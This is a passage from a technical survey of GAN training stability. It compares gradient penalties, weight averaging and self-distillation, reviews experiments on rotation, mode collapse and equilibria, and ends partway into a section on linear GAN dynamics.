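They are the same as with an R1 penalty of strength γb², but the damping acts on the generator. In the example of data on a line segment, this term also damps the generator's height θ, so the segment settles instead of moving up and down forever. Mescheder and colleagues expect the narrower penalty to behave better than consensus optimisation at stationary points that are not equilibria.

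The penalty also counteracts discretisation drift. For simultaneous steps, the harmful drift term in the generator's loss is −(h/4)|∇ψL|². Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty cancels this term exactly if γ = h/2, but γ must be greater than h to outweigh the discriminator's share of the drift as well. Rosca and colleagues used the same idea to design penalties that cancel the harmful terms, and report that these greatly improved GANs trained with simultaneous steps.

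The table compares the methods on the Dirac-GAN with the standard loss.

| Update rule | Squared multiplier per step | Steps to halve the error at h = 0.1 | Largest stable h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 + a² | never | none |
| Simultaneous, discriminator τ times faster | 1 + τa² | never | none |
| Extragradient | 1 − a² + a⁴ | 555 | 2 |
| Optimistic | about 1 − a² | 552 | 1.15 |
| Alternating, momentum −1/2 | about 1 − 0.3a² | 1,900 | 2 |
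| Consensus optimisation, γ = 1 | (1 − hγb²)² + a² | 29 | 1.6 |
| Nagarajan–Kolter penalty, γ = 1 | 1 − hγb² + a² | 61 | 1 |

### Averaging the weights

Many GANs keep a running average of the generator's weights and use the averaged generator to produce the final images. The averaged weights do not affect training. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) traces the practice to the Progressive Growing of GANs, whose weights fluctuated visibly during training, and reports that BigGAN and the StyleGAN family adopted it.

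A circular orbit shows why this works. The parameters spend equal time on opposite sides of the equilibrium, so their deviations largely cancel in a long average. Suppose the average follows the current weights at the rate p. It then also moves on a circle, but the radius is smaller by the factor

p/√(p² + b²).

At h = 0.1, an average that keeps 99.9% of its value at each step has p = 0.01 and moves in a circle with 2% of the original radius. Keeping 99.99% reduces this to 0.2%. The average never converges either, as long as p stays fixed. An equally weighted average over the whole run does converge, at a rate proportional to 1/t.

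Averaging the iterates works only if the orbit stays bounded. Under simultaneous steps on the Dirac-GAN, the radius of the running average eventually grows at the same rate as the orbit. The equilibrium must also lie near the centre of the orbit. In a deep network, a large orbit could be so distorted that its average gives a poor generator.

Fiez and Ratliff compared averages of different lengths. On CIFAR-10 with γ = 10 and equal learning rates, the FID fell from 29.4 with an average over roughly 100 updates to 26.3 with one over roughly 10,000. On CelebA's face images, it fell only from 7.4 to 7.1. Averaging also smooths out noise from the training batches, so these gains do not prove that the generators were circling.

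### Self-distillation

Nowinowski and Krawiec let the averaged generator take part in training. The active generator and its average receive the same noise, and the active generator pays a penalty if their images differ. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (α/2)(θ − φ)², where φ is the running average of θ. With equal learning rates, the equations near the equilibrium are

dθ/dt = −bψ − α(θ − φ),  dψ/dt = bθ,  dφ/dt = p(θ − φ).

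The eigenvalues solve

μ³ + (α + p)μ² + b²μ + pb² = 0.

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, all roots of such a cubic have negative real parts if and only if every coefficient is positive and the product of the two middle ones exceeds the last. The second condition is (α + p)b² > pb², which reduces to α > 0. Training therefore converges for every positive α if the average moves (p > 0). Nowinowski and Krawiec show that this also holds for unequal learning rates.

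The speed of convergence depends on how quickly the average follows the generator. With α = 0.1, p = 0.01 and the standard loss, the rotation decays at a rate of 0.05, the same as with R1 at γ = 0.1. But the average still has to reach the equilibrium, and it does so at a rate of only about 0.01. A faster average can also slow convergence. At p = 5, it follows the generator so closely that the penalty nearly vanishes, and the rotation decays at a rate of about 0.0005.

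The proof assumes infinitely small steps. Simultaneous updates with a finite step size h add an outward drift, so when the average is slow, α must be above roughly hb², which is 0.025 at h = 0.1.

For images, Nowinowski and Krawiec measured the difference between the two generators' outputs with a pretrained network that approximates human judgements of similarity. On a dataset of 256 × 256 pixel face images, the FID fell from 4.00 to 3.50 for StyleGAN2-ADA and from 3.90 to 3.15 for ProjectedGAN. It rose from 2.17 to 2.27 for the transformer-based StyleNAT.

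The pretrained network gives the generator information that the baseline lacks, which could explain part of the improvement. A version that compares pixels instead still reached 3.46 and 3.35 on the two convolutional models, so the gain does not depend on that network. It is less clear that damping causes the gain. StyleGAN models already use a gradient penalty, and a slowly changing target could help in other ways, such as reducing the effect of noisy batches.

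### What the methods cost in large networks

Unequal learning rates require no extra computation or memory, and averaging requires only one more copy of the generator's weights. Both are common in large GANs, although neither adds damping by itself. Optimistic updates require storing the previous gradients, and extragradient roughly doubles the computation per update.

Consensus optimisation, the Nagarajan–Kolter penalty and R1 all require differentiating a gradient. Consensus optimisation also requires this for the generator's gradient, and it can introduce false points of attraction. Self-distillation made training 51% to 59% slower for the two convolutional models with the pretrained network, and 12% to 18% slower with the pixel comparison.

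Methods that obtain their damping from the rotation also damp slowly rotating pairs of directions weakly. A large GAN can have many such pairs with different speeds, and the fastest pair limits the learning rate. With extragradient and consensus optimisation, the damping per step is proportional to the square of a pair's speed. If one pair rotates 100 times more slowly than the fastest, extragradient takes about 28,000 steps to halve that pair's error, even at the learning rate that is best for the fastest pair. R1 acts directly on the discriminator's slope, so how strongly it damps the discriminator does not depend on how fast a pair rotates.

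## What experiments on trained networks show

It is hard to tell whether a GAN trained on images has converged, because its losses keep fluctuating and nobody knows how far its parameters are from a correct solution. Mescheder and colleagues write that no metric reliably detects non-convergence in high dimensions. They therefore tested their theory first on two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the distance between the real and generated distributions.

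### Two-dimensional data

The experiments compared unregularised training, R1, R2, and WGAN-GP, the last with either one or five critic steps per generator step. Each method was tested on four distributions with six network designs, all with four layers of 8, 16 or 32 units. Every combination was run with two optimisers at four learning rates each, and every penalty was tried at three strengths. Training lasted 50,000 steps, and the score was the Wasserstein distance to the data, averaged over the last 10,000 steps. A generator that was still oscillating around the data would therefore score badly, even if its average position was correct.

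R1 and R2 did about equally well, and slightly better than the other methods. The margin is hard to interpret because the comparison uses only the best setting of each method, and the penalised methods had 24 settings to choose from while unregularised training had 8. The comparison also doesn't show how often the other runs failed.

The trained discriminators are more informative than the distances. When the data formed a circle, R1 and R2 produced a discriminator that was zero on the circle and in a neighbourhood around it, the equilibrium that the convergence theorem assumes. Unregularised training and WGAN-GP instead ended in energy solutions, so even unregularised training can settle when the data has no density, if the discriminator is flexible enough.

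### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Mescheder and colleagues trained a small convolutional GAN without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. They tracked its inception score, which is high when a classifier assigns each generated image to a class with confidence and the images cover many classes. Training was unstable without regularisation but stable with either R1 or R2 at γ = 10.

WGAN-GP also did well, with either one or five critic steps. Mescheder and colleagues call this surprising, since WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. The inception score does not distinguish between WGAN-GP converging to an energy or full-rank solution and circling the equilibrium so closely that the images did not suffer.

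The largest test in "Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?" used all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels, with 26-layer networks. Without a penalty, the generator quickly collapsed to a few kinds of image. With the R1 penalty, it trained stably for 500,000 steps and reached an inception score of about 30. In a separate comparison on the same data, R1 scored higher than WGAN-GP with one critic step. R1 also made it possible to train directly on 1024 × 1024 pixel images of faces, whereas earlier work had increased the resolution in stages.

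These results are good evidence that R1 is useful, but they do not confirm the theory's explanation of why. The theory applies near a correct solution, and the ImageNet generator collapsed early in training, probably long before it was near one. R1 also limits the discriminator's slope at real samples throughout training, which may help for reasons unrelated to damping at the equilibrium.

### Do deep networks rotate?

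Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked for the rotation directly. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of 10,000 numbers drawn from two Gaussians.

Their first test uses the straight line in parameter space from the random starting point to the best parameters found in training. They computed the cosine of the angle between this line and the gradient vector field at each point along the line and a little beyond its end. If the end point only attracts the parameters, the cosine is near 1 before it and near −1 after it. If the parameters only rotate, the field is perpendicular to the line and the cosine is near zero, except for a bump close to the end. The bump appears because the line never hits the centre of rotation exactly, so it briefly runs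 along one of the small circles around the centre.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both losses produced a bump and a change of sign, so the parameters were rotating and approaching the end point at the same time. One run on the Gaussian data showed a clear bump but no change of sign, which indicates almost pure rotation.

Berard and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the end points. Many had large imaginary parts, which confirms the rotation. In most runs, all the computed eigenvalues were on the stable side of the imaginary axis. They lay close to the axis with the non-saturating loss and extended further into the stable side with WGAN-GP.

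WGAN-GP's stronger damping is compatible with its failure on the Dirac-GAN, because in the planar version of that example the penalty's damping draws the parameters to a circle around the data point, not to the point itself. Stable eigenvalues at the end of WGAN-GP training therefore do not imply that the generator has reached the data distribution.

On the Gaussian data, plain gradient descent was unstable and its gradient kept fluctuating strongly, while extragradient brought the gradient close to zero. The theory predicts this for a weakly damped game, because extragradient obtains its damping from rotation. The two Gaussians are broad and have a density, so a thin data distribution cannot have caused the instability. Rotation with too little damping for the chosen learning rate can evidently arise in other ways.

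The eigenvalue measurements only partly test the theory. Berard and colleagues computed only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude, because computing all of them is impractical for deep networks. They could therefore have missed an undamped pair that rotates slowly, since its eigenvalues would be small. They also did not compare data of different dimensions while keeping everything else the same, so the measurements show rotation in real GANs but not whether missing densities cause it.

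### Training stops at saddle points

Berard and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix of each player's loss to test whether training had reached a Nash equilibrium. The generator's matrix always had clearly negative eigenvalues, so the generator was at a saddle point and could have lowered its loss further with the discriminator held fixed. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The generators still produced good images.

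A point can be stable for both players together without being a minimum of either player's loss. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off a still saddle but stays on one that rotates fast enough. The quadratic discriminator on the Dirac-GAN shows the same effect. With the standard loss, R1 at γ = 1 and ψ₁ = −0.1, the discriminator's score has a slight peak at the data point, so the generator could lower its loss by moving in either direction. But the point is stable, with eigenvalues of about −0.22 and −0.68, because the discriminator tilts as soon as the generator moves and pushes the generator back.

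The negative curvature also means that these networks did not stop at the equilibria in the convergence theorems, where the generator's loss never has negative curvature. The theorems assume that the generator reproduces the data exactly, and real generators probably do not.

### Stability and mode coverage on StackedMNIST

The ImageNet test could not separate convergence from mode collapse, because the unpenalised generator was unstable and collapsed at the same time. Huang and colleagues separated the two with StackedMNIST, a dataset of colour images that each combine three handwritten digits. The 1,000 combinations, or modes, are equally common, and a classifier trained on single digits can recognise which modes a generator produces.

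The same small network was trained with four objectives. The last column of the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated distribution over modes and the uniform distribution, which is zero when the two match.

| Loss | Penalty | Training | Modes covered | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | R1 | diverged | – | – |
| Relativistic pairing | R1 | diverged | – | – |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | stable | 693 | 0.927 |
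| Relativistic pairing | R1 and R2 | stable | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Here the penalties determined whether training was stable, and the loss determined how many modes the generator covered. The classic loss with both penalties, which has a local convergence guarantee, trained without trouble but missed 307 of the 1000 modes. It also covered the other 693 unevenly, with a divergence of 0.93. If the generator had produced those modes equally often, the divergence would have been log(1000/693), or about 0.37.

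The failure of R1 alone is consistent with the convergence theorem. The theorem covers R1 with both losses, but only close to an equilibrium, where R1 and R2 have the same effect. At the start of training, real and generated samples are far apart, and R1 does not penalize the discriminator's slope at the generated ones. In the runs that diverged, this slope exploded. Huang and colleagues tried values of γ from 0.1 to 100 with the relativistic loss, and none worked.

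The comparison does not include R2 alone, so it leaves open whether stability required both penalties or only R2. R1 alone is sometimes enough, as it was for Mescheder and colleagues on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues themselves report stable training with R1 for a simplified StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces. Local theory cannot predict which networks need more than R1, because it does not describe how training gets close to an equilibrium.

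### Why the classic loss misses modes

A theorem in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) may explain the missing modes. The theorem assumes that the generated samples are points that can move freely and that the discriminator is always the best continuous function for their current positions, so the loss depends only on those positions.

Sun and colleagues use half of the objective L. With two real points, x₁ and x₂, and two generated points, this makes the loss 0 if the discriminator can separate the real points from the generated ones, and −log 2 (about −0.693) if each real point coincides with one generated point.

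Now suppose that both generated points are at x₁. One in three samples there is real, so the best discriminator assigns a probability of 1/3 to being real, and it recognises x₂ with certainty. The loss is

(log(1/3) + 2 log(2/3))/4 ≈ −0.477.

To reach the correct solution, one generated point has to leave x₁ and travel to x₂. While it is on its way, the discriminator can identify it with certainty, and only the matched pair at x₁ contributes to the loss:

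(log(1/2) + log(1/2))/4 ≈ −0.347.

The loss has to rise from −0.477 to −0.347 before it can fall to −0.693. The collapsed state is therefore a local minimum, even though it misses half the data.

The relativistic pairing loss removes this barrier by comparing each generated point with its own real partner. If both generated points are at x₁, the pair whose real point is x₁ contributes −log 2 and the other pair contributes 0, so the average loss is −0.347. The loss stays at −0.347 as the generated point paired with x₂ moves away from x₁, then drops to −0.693 when that point reaches x₂.

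For n distinct real points and n generated points, Sun and colleagues proved that the classic loss has

nⁿ − n!

bad local minima. These are all the ways of placing the generated points on real ones so that at least two share a place. With ten points, that is 99.96% of all such placements. The result also covers the hinge and least-squares losses. For the relativistic loss, they proved that a path leads from every position to the correct solution without the loss ever rising. This requires a concave loss function that is negative at zero and has 0 as its least upper bound, so it includes the standard choice of f but excludes the Wasserstein loss f(t) = t. Both results carry over to networks if the generator can move its samples along any path and both networks are expressive enough.

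Sun and colleagues note that an algorithm may be unable to follow such a path. For separate points, the loss under an optimal discriminator is constant almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, so its gradient gives no direction. In the Dirac-GAN, which has one real and one generated point, the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bad minima, yet the parameters circle forever. Sun and colleagues call non-convergence and the global landscape "orthogonal". StackedMNIST supports this view with the opposite case, in which a classic GAN is stable but misses almost a third of the modes.

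### Testing the landscape theorem

Sun and colleagues looked for the bad minima in a GAN trained on two clusters of numbers, around 0 and 4. With the classic loss, the generated samples gathered near 0, and the discriminator's loss repeatedly fell to about 0.48, which is the theoretical value for the collapsed state with its sign reversed. At step 2,800, the discriminator assigned a probability of being real of about 1/3 to the cluster near 0 and about 1 to the cluster near 4, also as calculated. The minimum slowed training, but the generator eventually escaped. With the relativistic loss, it escaped after about 800 steps, roughly three times as fast. Wider networks escaped sooner with either loss.

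Sun and colleagues' image experiments measure only sample quality. On CIFAR-10, switching a plain convolutional GAN to the relativistic loss lowered the FID from 49.1 to 33.8. With spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each discriminator layer can amplify its input, the FID fell only from 28.1 to 27.2. For a residual network with a quarter of the usual channels, it fell from 45.2 to 31.3. On STL-10 without spectral normalisation, the relativistic loss gave a slightly worse FID, 52.5 against 50.4. Sun and colleagues had predicted larger gains for narrow networks, and most of their comparisons agree, but FID cannot show whether a bad minimum caused the difference.

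Combining the relativistic loss with weight averaging, which reduces the effect of cycling, gave roughly the sum of their individual benefits, as one would expect if the two methods address separate problems.

### How much the loss contributes to R3GAN

Huang and colleagues used the relativistic loss with both penalties to build R3GAN, a convolutional GAN without most of the special techniques of the StyleGAN family. On 256 × 256 pixel images of faces, it reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. It reached 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 2.09 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with a single pass through the generator. On StackedMNIST, this larger model covered all 1,000 modes with a divergence of 0.029.

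The low FID comes mostly from the architecture. In shorter runs on the face data, Huang and colleagues first trained StyleGAN2 without its special features, using R1, and got an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and better network designs lowered it further to 7.05. They argue that the stable loss made these designs possible, but they did not train the final design with the old loss in these runs, so the scores alone do not establish this.

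Their settings show that the Dirac-GAN is of little use for choosing the penalty strength γ. They lower γ tenfold early in training, but from 150 to 15 for the large face images and from 0.05 to 0.005 for CIFAR-10. They also train without momentum. Momentum is harmful on the Dirac-GAN too, and they report that training often failed because of momentum, a high learning rate, normalisation layers or the lack of a convergent objective.

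### Transformer GANs

Two papers from 2026 apply the same loss, with finite-difference versions of R1 and R2, to transformers. In both, the training data are ImageNet images, each compressed to 4,096 numbers (32 × 32 × 4), which a fixed network converts back into 256 × 256 pixel images.

Hyun and colleagues' generator reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs, and larger versions consistently did better. FID measures quality, which depends on more than the loss. For example, training the discriminator to also match the features of a large pretrained vision network considerably improved the FID.

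One of their experiments concerns stability. Their second-smallest model diverged when they trained it at the smallest model's learning rate. It converged when they made the learning rate inversely proportional to the network's width, and this rule worked for all four sizes. They explain that a wider network changes its output more at each step. This fits the theory's limit on the learning rate, but the model was trained from scratch, so the experiment did not test the limit near an equilibrium.

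In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin and colleagues report that the penalties did not stop nearly standard transformers from diverging. Training failed at all three penalty strengths they tried, equivalent to γ = 0.2, 0.5 and 1, with an FID above 170 after 20 epochs. Training worked when they added a term to the generator's loss that penalises the squared distance between the noise z and the output G(z). The best combination had an FID of about 54 after the same number of epochs.

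Their generator receives as many noise values as it has outputs, so its distribution can have a density, but training still diverged. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the generator continually drifting between many equally good ways of mapping the noise to images. The extra term favours the mapping that moves the noise the least.

Damping offers another possible explanation. Place the data of the Dirac-GAN at a point c, with the discriminator ψ(x − c) and R1, and add λθ² to the generator's loss, as their term would for noise centred on zero. For the standard loss and small slopes,

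dθ/dt = −ψ/2 − 2λθ,  dψ/dt = (θ − c)/2 − γψ.

The term adds damping of 2λ to the generator, but it also makes the generator stop at c/(1 + 8γλ) instead of c, so λ has to shrink during training for the generator to reach the data. Lin and colleagues also found in practice that the weight had to shrink. After 100 epochs, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, while gradually lowering it to 0.01 gave 8.5. Their largest standard model eventually reached an FID of 2.38.

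This experiment tests whether training succeeds from a random start, which local convergence theorems do not guarantee. It is too narrow to show that gradient penalties cannot stabilise a standard transformer. The three penalty strengths differ by only a factor of five, whereas Huang and colleagues needed values that differed by a factor of thousands across datasets. Hyun and colleagues trained transformers on the same kind of data without the extra term, but they also modified the architecture and added the pretrained features, so we cannot tell from the two papers which difference mattered.

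## What the result leaves of theoretical guarantees

With R1 or R2, local convergence no longer requires a density, but the theorem still assumes that a suitable equilibrium exists, that training starts near it, that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and that the gradients are exact averages over the data distribution. Nobody can verify these premises for a large network, and a finite training set rules some of them out.

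### Starting far from the equilibrium

The theorem guarantees convergence from some neighbourhood of the equilibrium but does not say how large that neighbourhood is. Mescheder and colleagues point out that the theorem does not establish global convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their conditions allow bad equilibria farther away.

The earlier example with data uniform on [−1, 1], the generator θz and the discriminator wx² has such a bad equilibrium. With the standard loss and R1, training converges locally to θ = 1 and w = 0. But if training starts at θ = 0, the generator outputs only the point 0, and its gradient is zero because it has a factor of θ. The discriminator learns to score this point above the real ones until R1 stops it, at w ≈ −0.12 for γ = 1. The generator's output is then at the maximum of the score, and neither θ nor w changes.

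This is complete mode collapse at a point where both gradients are zero. The point is unstable because a small θ grows by a factor of e about every 25 units of time. Training therefore escapes from almost every starting point, but a run that comes close to this point may appear to have converged.

Nagarajan and Kolter think global convergence is plausible for simple cases such as a linear generator with a quadratic discriminator, based on their plots of the training paths. For large networks, the starting point clearly matters. On StackedMNIST, training with R1 alone diverged before it got close enough to equilibrium for the local theorem to apply.

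### When the generator cannot reproduce the data

Many GANs restrict the generator, for example by spectral normalisation, so it may be unable to match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) showed in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that the game can then lack a Nash equilibrium.

In Farnia and Ozdaglar's one-dimensional example, the data are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1. The generator outputs az + b with |a| at most 1, so its best distribution, at a = 1 and b = 0, is too narrow. In the sign convention used here, the optimal Wasserstein critic for this generator is D(x) = −|x|, which is highest at the centre because the generator puts too much probability there. The generator can do better against this critic by moving its mean away from the data's, which lowers its average score from −0.80 at b = 0 to −1.17 at b = 1. The best generator is therefore not part of a Nash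 equilibrium, and they prove that no other generator is either. They prove similar results for the original GAN loss with an unrestricted discriminator.

If the generator is too wide instead, with σ < 1 and |a| at least 1, the optimal critic is |x|. The generator cannot lower its score by moving, so this game does have a Nash equilibrium even though no generator matches the data.

Training may settle without a Nash equilibrium. To see this, take the too-narrow generator with the Wasserstein loss, the critic w₂x² + w₁x and the R1 penalty. Training pushes a up to its limit of 1, and w₂ settles at −(σ² − 1)/(4γσ²). This is negative, so the critic has a hill at the centre. Near b = w₁ = 0, the other two parameters follow

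db/dt = −2w₂b − w₁,  dw₁/dt = b − γw₁.

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts if

γ² > (σ² − 1)/(2σ²).

For σ = 2, the penalty weight γ must be above about 0.61 for training to converge locally. Above that value, the critic tilts whenever the generator moves away from its best setting and pushes it back. Below it, the critic is too steep and the generator spirals away. So in this example, the usual guarantee of local convergence for every positive γ fails when the generator cannot match the data.

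Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases the generator's objective fell quickly and its images lost all quality. At a Nash equilibrium the objective could not have fallen, so none of the GANs had reached one. The test cannot show whether no equilibrium existed or training had failed to find one. A generator that circles the correct solution of the Dirac-GAN would also leave the data if someone froze the discriminator's slope.

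As a replacement for the Nash equilibrium, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which the discriminator may improve its response at a cost that grows with the distance it moves:

L_prox(θ, ψ) = max over ψ′ of L(θ, ψ′) − λ|ψ′ − ψ|².

(They measure the distance between the discriminators as functions. In the Dirac-GAN, the difference in slope serves the same purpose.) With the Wasserstein loss, the Dirac-GAN's modified objective is

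θψ + θ²/(4λ).

The extra term is exactly the Nagarajan–Kolter penalty with γ = 1/(2λ), so it damps the generator and training converges.

The 2021 paper *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* says that a proximal equilibrium becomes a Nash equilibrium when λ is very large, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the discriminator always responds optimally, when λ is near zero. The paper treats proximal equilibria as guaranteed to exist in general, but Farnia and Ozdaglar claim a proof only for Wasserstein GANs. Their proof also does not show that gradient steps reach a proximal equilibrium.

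### Does an equilibrium exist?

A GAN game between networks of limited size may have no equilibrium in which each player uses one fixed strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no such equilibrium, and *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) notes that games like it are easy to turn into small GANs.

They also prove that an approximate equilibrium exists when the discriminator has p parameters and a small generator network can produce any single point, at least approximately. To construct it, they draw about p log(p)/ε² random points from the data distribution, build one small generator for each point, and combine these into a network that picks one at random. With high probability, no discriminator of the given size can gain more than about ε against this combined generator. It therefore forms an approximate equilibrium with a discriminator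 that gives every sample the same score. The combined generator needs roughly p² parameters.

This equilibrium is of little use for the local theorems. It limits how much each player can gain by moving, but the eigenvalue test requires zero gradients, and the gradients there may not be zero. The generator has also only memorised a list of samples, so its distribution is almost a sum of point masses.

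Arora and colleagues found mixtures useful in practice. On CIFAR-10, five generators trained with five discriminators reached an inception score of 7.72, against 7.34 for a single GAN about five times the usual size. But the score does not measure how close training came to an equilibrium, and they write that convergence "remains widely open". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, still notes that existence theorems of this kind leave open whether stochastic gradient methods find the equilibrium and whether the generator covers all modes.

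### A training set is a sum of point masses

A training set has no density even if the distribution of all photographs has one. The theorem's assumptions then fail for either choice of target. If the target is the training set, a continuous generator with Gaussian noise cannot reproduce it, because the generator's support is connected and the set of images is not. If the target is the wider distribution behind the images, the generator may be able to match it, but the gradients contain errors that do not average out, because training reuses the same images. Mescheder and colleagues left both the unrealizable case and finite samples to future work.

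A generator that memorised the training set exactly would also leave very little damping. K_DD would be an average over n images, so its rank could not exceed n. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a discriminator of 5 million parameters, at least 4.95 million independent changes to the discriminator would have no first-order effect on any real score. Many of these changes could be harmless, but the loss would damp none of them. R1 also penalises the discriminator's 3,072 slopes at each image, which gives up to about 154 million conditions, enough in principle to cover every parameter.

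### Discriminators that memorise the data

A finite training set causes problems well before a generator could memorise it. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, note that a batch of generated samples shares no point with the training set, with probability 1, even if the generator has learned the underlying distribution perfectly. Some discriminator can therefore always separate the two sets, and its success is no measure of the generator's quality. The argument requires a generator that never maps a positive share of its noise to a single point, so it excludes the Dirac-GAN.

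If the discriminator's scores for a real and a generated sample differ by Δ and the samples are a distance r apart, its slope somewhere between them is at least Δ/r. If Δ stays fixed as the generated sample approaches the real one, this slope grows without limit. Thanh-Tung and colleagues use this to explain mode collapse. A single very large slope can dominate the average gradient of a batch and pull many generated samples towards the same real image.

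The real images stay the same during training, while the generated samples change at every step, so the discriminator cannot memorise the generated samples for long. It could, however, memorise the real images by giving low scores only in a narrow pit around each one. How well a penalty prevents such pits depends on where it is applied. Suppose each pit has depth Δ and width w, and the generator spreads its samples over k dimensions around the real image.

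- R1 costs nothing if the bottom of the pit is flat, because it checks the slope only at the real image.
- R2 applies wherever generated samples fall. The slope in the pit is about Δ/w, but a sample lands there with a probability proportional to w to the power k. The cost is thus proportional to Δ² times w to the power k − 2, and for k above 2 it vanishes as the pit narrows.
- A penalty at random points on the line between a real and a generated sample always has a chance of hitting the pit, since the line ends in it. If the two samples are a distance r apart, a fraction w/r of the line lies in the pit, and the cost is proportional to Δ²/(wr). Narrow pits are then very expensive.

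Thanh-Tung and colleagues propose a penalty of this last kind:

λ · E[|∇D(x̂)|²], with x̂ a random point on the line between a real and a generated sample.

This penalty applies at the same points as WGAN-GP but pulls the slope towards zero instead of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a score difference of Δ over a distance r incurs a penalty of at least λΔ²/r². For a single pair of nearby samples and the standard loss, the best difference is then about r²/(4λ). The slope between the samples is about r/(4λ), so it goes to zero as they approach each other.

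They infer local convergence from Mescheder and colleagues' Dirac-GAN analysis and do not prove it separately for general networks. Kim and colleagues' theorem covers these penalty points, but for the Wasserstein loss.

The experiments support the penalty, with some reservations. On MNIST with five discriminator updates per generator update, GANs with other penalties or none learned nothing in 10,000 iterations, while a GAN with the new penalty produced recognisable digits after 1,000. On ImageNet, the new penalty gave consistently higher inception scores than a zero-centred penalty applied only at the samples. On a ring of eight Gaussians, the generator also produced points between the clusters. Thanh-Tung and colleagues count this as good generalisation, but the target distribution has almost no probability there.

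The pit calculation describes what each penalty allows, but ordinary training does not necessarily produce such pits. R3GAN, for example, trained well with only R1 and R2.

### Small discriminators and random batches

A smaller discriminator cannot memorise as much. Arora and colleagues proved that if a training sample contains well over p log(p)/ε² examples, no discriminator with p parameters can distinguish it from the underlying distribution by more than ε. But the same bound prevents the discriminator from detecting a generator that only repeats such a sample. Image discriminators also often have more parameters than there are training images, and the theorem does not apply to those.

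The exact divergences lack this protection. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between a Gaussian and any finite sample from it is log 2, its largest possible value, because the Gaussian has a density and the sample's distribution is a sum of point masses. The Wasserstein distance is continuous but does not solve the problem in high dimensions. Arora and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian whose samples have a typical length of 1, the Wasserstein distance between the Gaussian and its sample stays above 1.1 unless the number of samples grows faster than any power of the dimension.

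Random batches add another error, but this error does not replace the missing damping. At the equilibrium, the noise in the discriminator's gradient comes from differences in ∇ψD between the samples in a batch. If a change to the discriminator leaves every real score at zero, these differences are zero in that direction. For data on a line segment, random batches therefore disturb the slope along the segment, which is already damped, but not the slope across it.

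### Optimal rates for a game that someone has solved

Statistical theory is much more favorable to GANs on low-dimensional data. In *Minimax Rate of Distribution Estimation on Unknown Submanifold under Adversarial Losses*, Tang and Yang (2022) determined how fast the error of the best possible estimator falls with the number of samples n when the data lie on an unknown surface. The rate depends on the surface's dimension d, not on the number of pixels.

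Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, proved that a suitable WGAN reaches this rate. For d above 2, its error in Wasserstein distance is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

n^(−(β + 1)/(2β + d)),

where β measures the smoothness of the data distribution. With d = 40 and β = 2, halving the error requires about 26,000 times as much data. If d were ImageNet's 150,528 pixel values, the required factor would have more than 15,000 digits.

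The theorem is about the generator that exactly solves

min over G of max over D of the average of D(G(z)) − D(x) on the samples.

It does not cover how to find this generator. Stéphanovitch and colleagues call their main estimator tractable because its network classes are computable, but computability is a much weaker property than convergence of gradient training.

A point mass shows how wide the gap is. One of their models allows distributions with point masses, including a distribution that consists of a single one. For data at 0 and a critic with slope at most 1, the inner maximum is |θ|, so a single real sample is enough to find the exact solution θ = 0. Gradient training on the same problem circles forever. (Their proof for this general model also uses a class of discriminators that nobody can compute in practice.)

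*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) adds a separate term, ε_opt, to its GAN bounds for the gap between the objective that training reaches and the true minimum. For noiseless data on a low-dimensional set, the bound consists of ε_opt and a statistical term that depends on the set's dimension. In a Dirac-GAN that circles at radius r, the optimisation error oscillates between 0 and r, however many samples or steps training uses.

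Later work extends the statistical result to more general surfaces. The 2023 estimator requires a surface that a smooth map can produce from a torus. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) combines several local maps and picks one at random for each sample, which allows closed surfaces of any topology. In its experiments, the method did as well as or better than a WGAN and a diffusion model. Using several maps removes a limit on what a generator can represent, but does not show that adversarial gradient steps converge.

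### Exact dynamics of a linear GAN

Global convergence guarantees exist for a few restricted models. For example, the Dirac-GAN with R1 regularization converges from every starting point if the steps are infinitely small. Becker and colleagues rule out a general guarantee for kernel discriminators with an example in which a generated point moves away forever.

Bond and Doğan describe the whole course of training for a GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator, although their convergence results are local. As the number of data dimensions N grows, the alignment between the learned subspace and the one hidden in the noisy data approaches the solution of a deterministic differential equation. The expected deviation from this solution is at most proportional to 1/√N over a number of steps proportional to N.

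Suppose the generator's hidden variables have the same second moments as those of the data. Let τ be the discriminator's learning rate, τ_G the generator's, and η the variance of the noise. Training leaves complete failure and perfect recovery is stable if every direction of the subspace has a signal strength λ with

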